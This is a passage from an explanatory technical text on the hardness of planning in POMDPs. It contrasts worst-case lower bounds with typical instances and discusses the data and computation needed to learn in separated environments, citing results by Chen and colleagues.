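The new algorithm does not make planning faster. According to the Computational Complexity post, it does not speed up problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Planning problems have a similar obstacle, since a formula that checks a policy's value needs many extra variables for the arithmetic. The post also says that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false.

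### Worst cases and typical instances

All these lower bounds are worst-case results. They show that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but not how common those inputs are or whether anyone would want to solve them. The POMDP for the 200-variable formula repeats the same task 840 million times, and its difficulty comes entirely from trials with a probability of one in a million. A maintenance problem is unlikely to look like this. Dobson and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems are easy in practice because real instances have more structure.

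The hardness results still matter in practice because they rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every model, so someone who relies on a heuristic needs another way to judge its plans. Golowich and colleagues observe that practical POMDP methods have had some success but at best find plans that small changes cannot improve. Such plans can still be far from optimal.

The algorithms' running times are also worst-case bounds. A quasipolynomial bound for fixed ρ covers every set of transitions, including those designed to make planning difficult, so a particular problem may need a much smaller table. A planner can check whether the guarantee applies to a given model by computing ρ with the linear program.

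### Computation and data

So far the planner has had a full description of the model, or of each candidate model. If it has to learn the model from experience, the amount of data it needs is a separate difficulty from the computation. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and only shows whether the whole code is right. Someone who knows the code can plan immediately, but anyone else may need 10,000 attempts, however fast their computer is. In the POMDP built from a formula, the planner knows every probability and needs no data, but finding a good policy can take enormous computation.

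Chen and colleagues study both costs for separated environments. In their learning problem, each episode draws a new environment from the same unknown list, and the planner never finds out which one it was. Without separation, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of environments. With δ-strong separation, the length of an episode is decisive:

- If episodes are shorter than a constant times log(L/ε)/δ², no algorithm can always learn a near-optimal policy from polynomially many of them.
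- If episodes are somewhat longer than this, the number needed grows at most like L²S⁴A²H⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Long episodes help because the planner can identify its environment and use the rest of the episode to learn about it. In short episodes, it observes only a mixture of several environments. Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound by adding signals that satisfy the separation condition but reveal almost nothing before the episode ends.

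The effect is especially sharp when any N consecutive states, with the actions between them, identify the environment with certainty. The number of episodes needed to learn then grows exponentially with N if episodes last N steps, but only polynomially if they last 2N steps. For N = 20 and two actions, learning from 20-step episodes can take on the order of 2^19, or about 500,000, episodes. These lower bounds are on the number of episodes, not computation time, so they would hold even if P equalled NP, and the refutation of ETH does not affect them.

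Longer episodes don't make planning faster, because the planner still has to decide how to act before it has identified the environment. An algorithm that needs little data may also still need a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues' learning algorithm repeatedly searches for the most favourable combination of a policy and a model that fits the data so far. Their bound limits the number of episodes this takes, but not the time each search takes.
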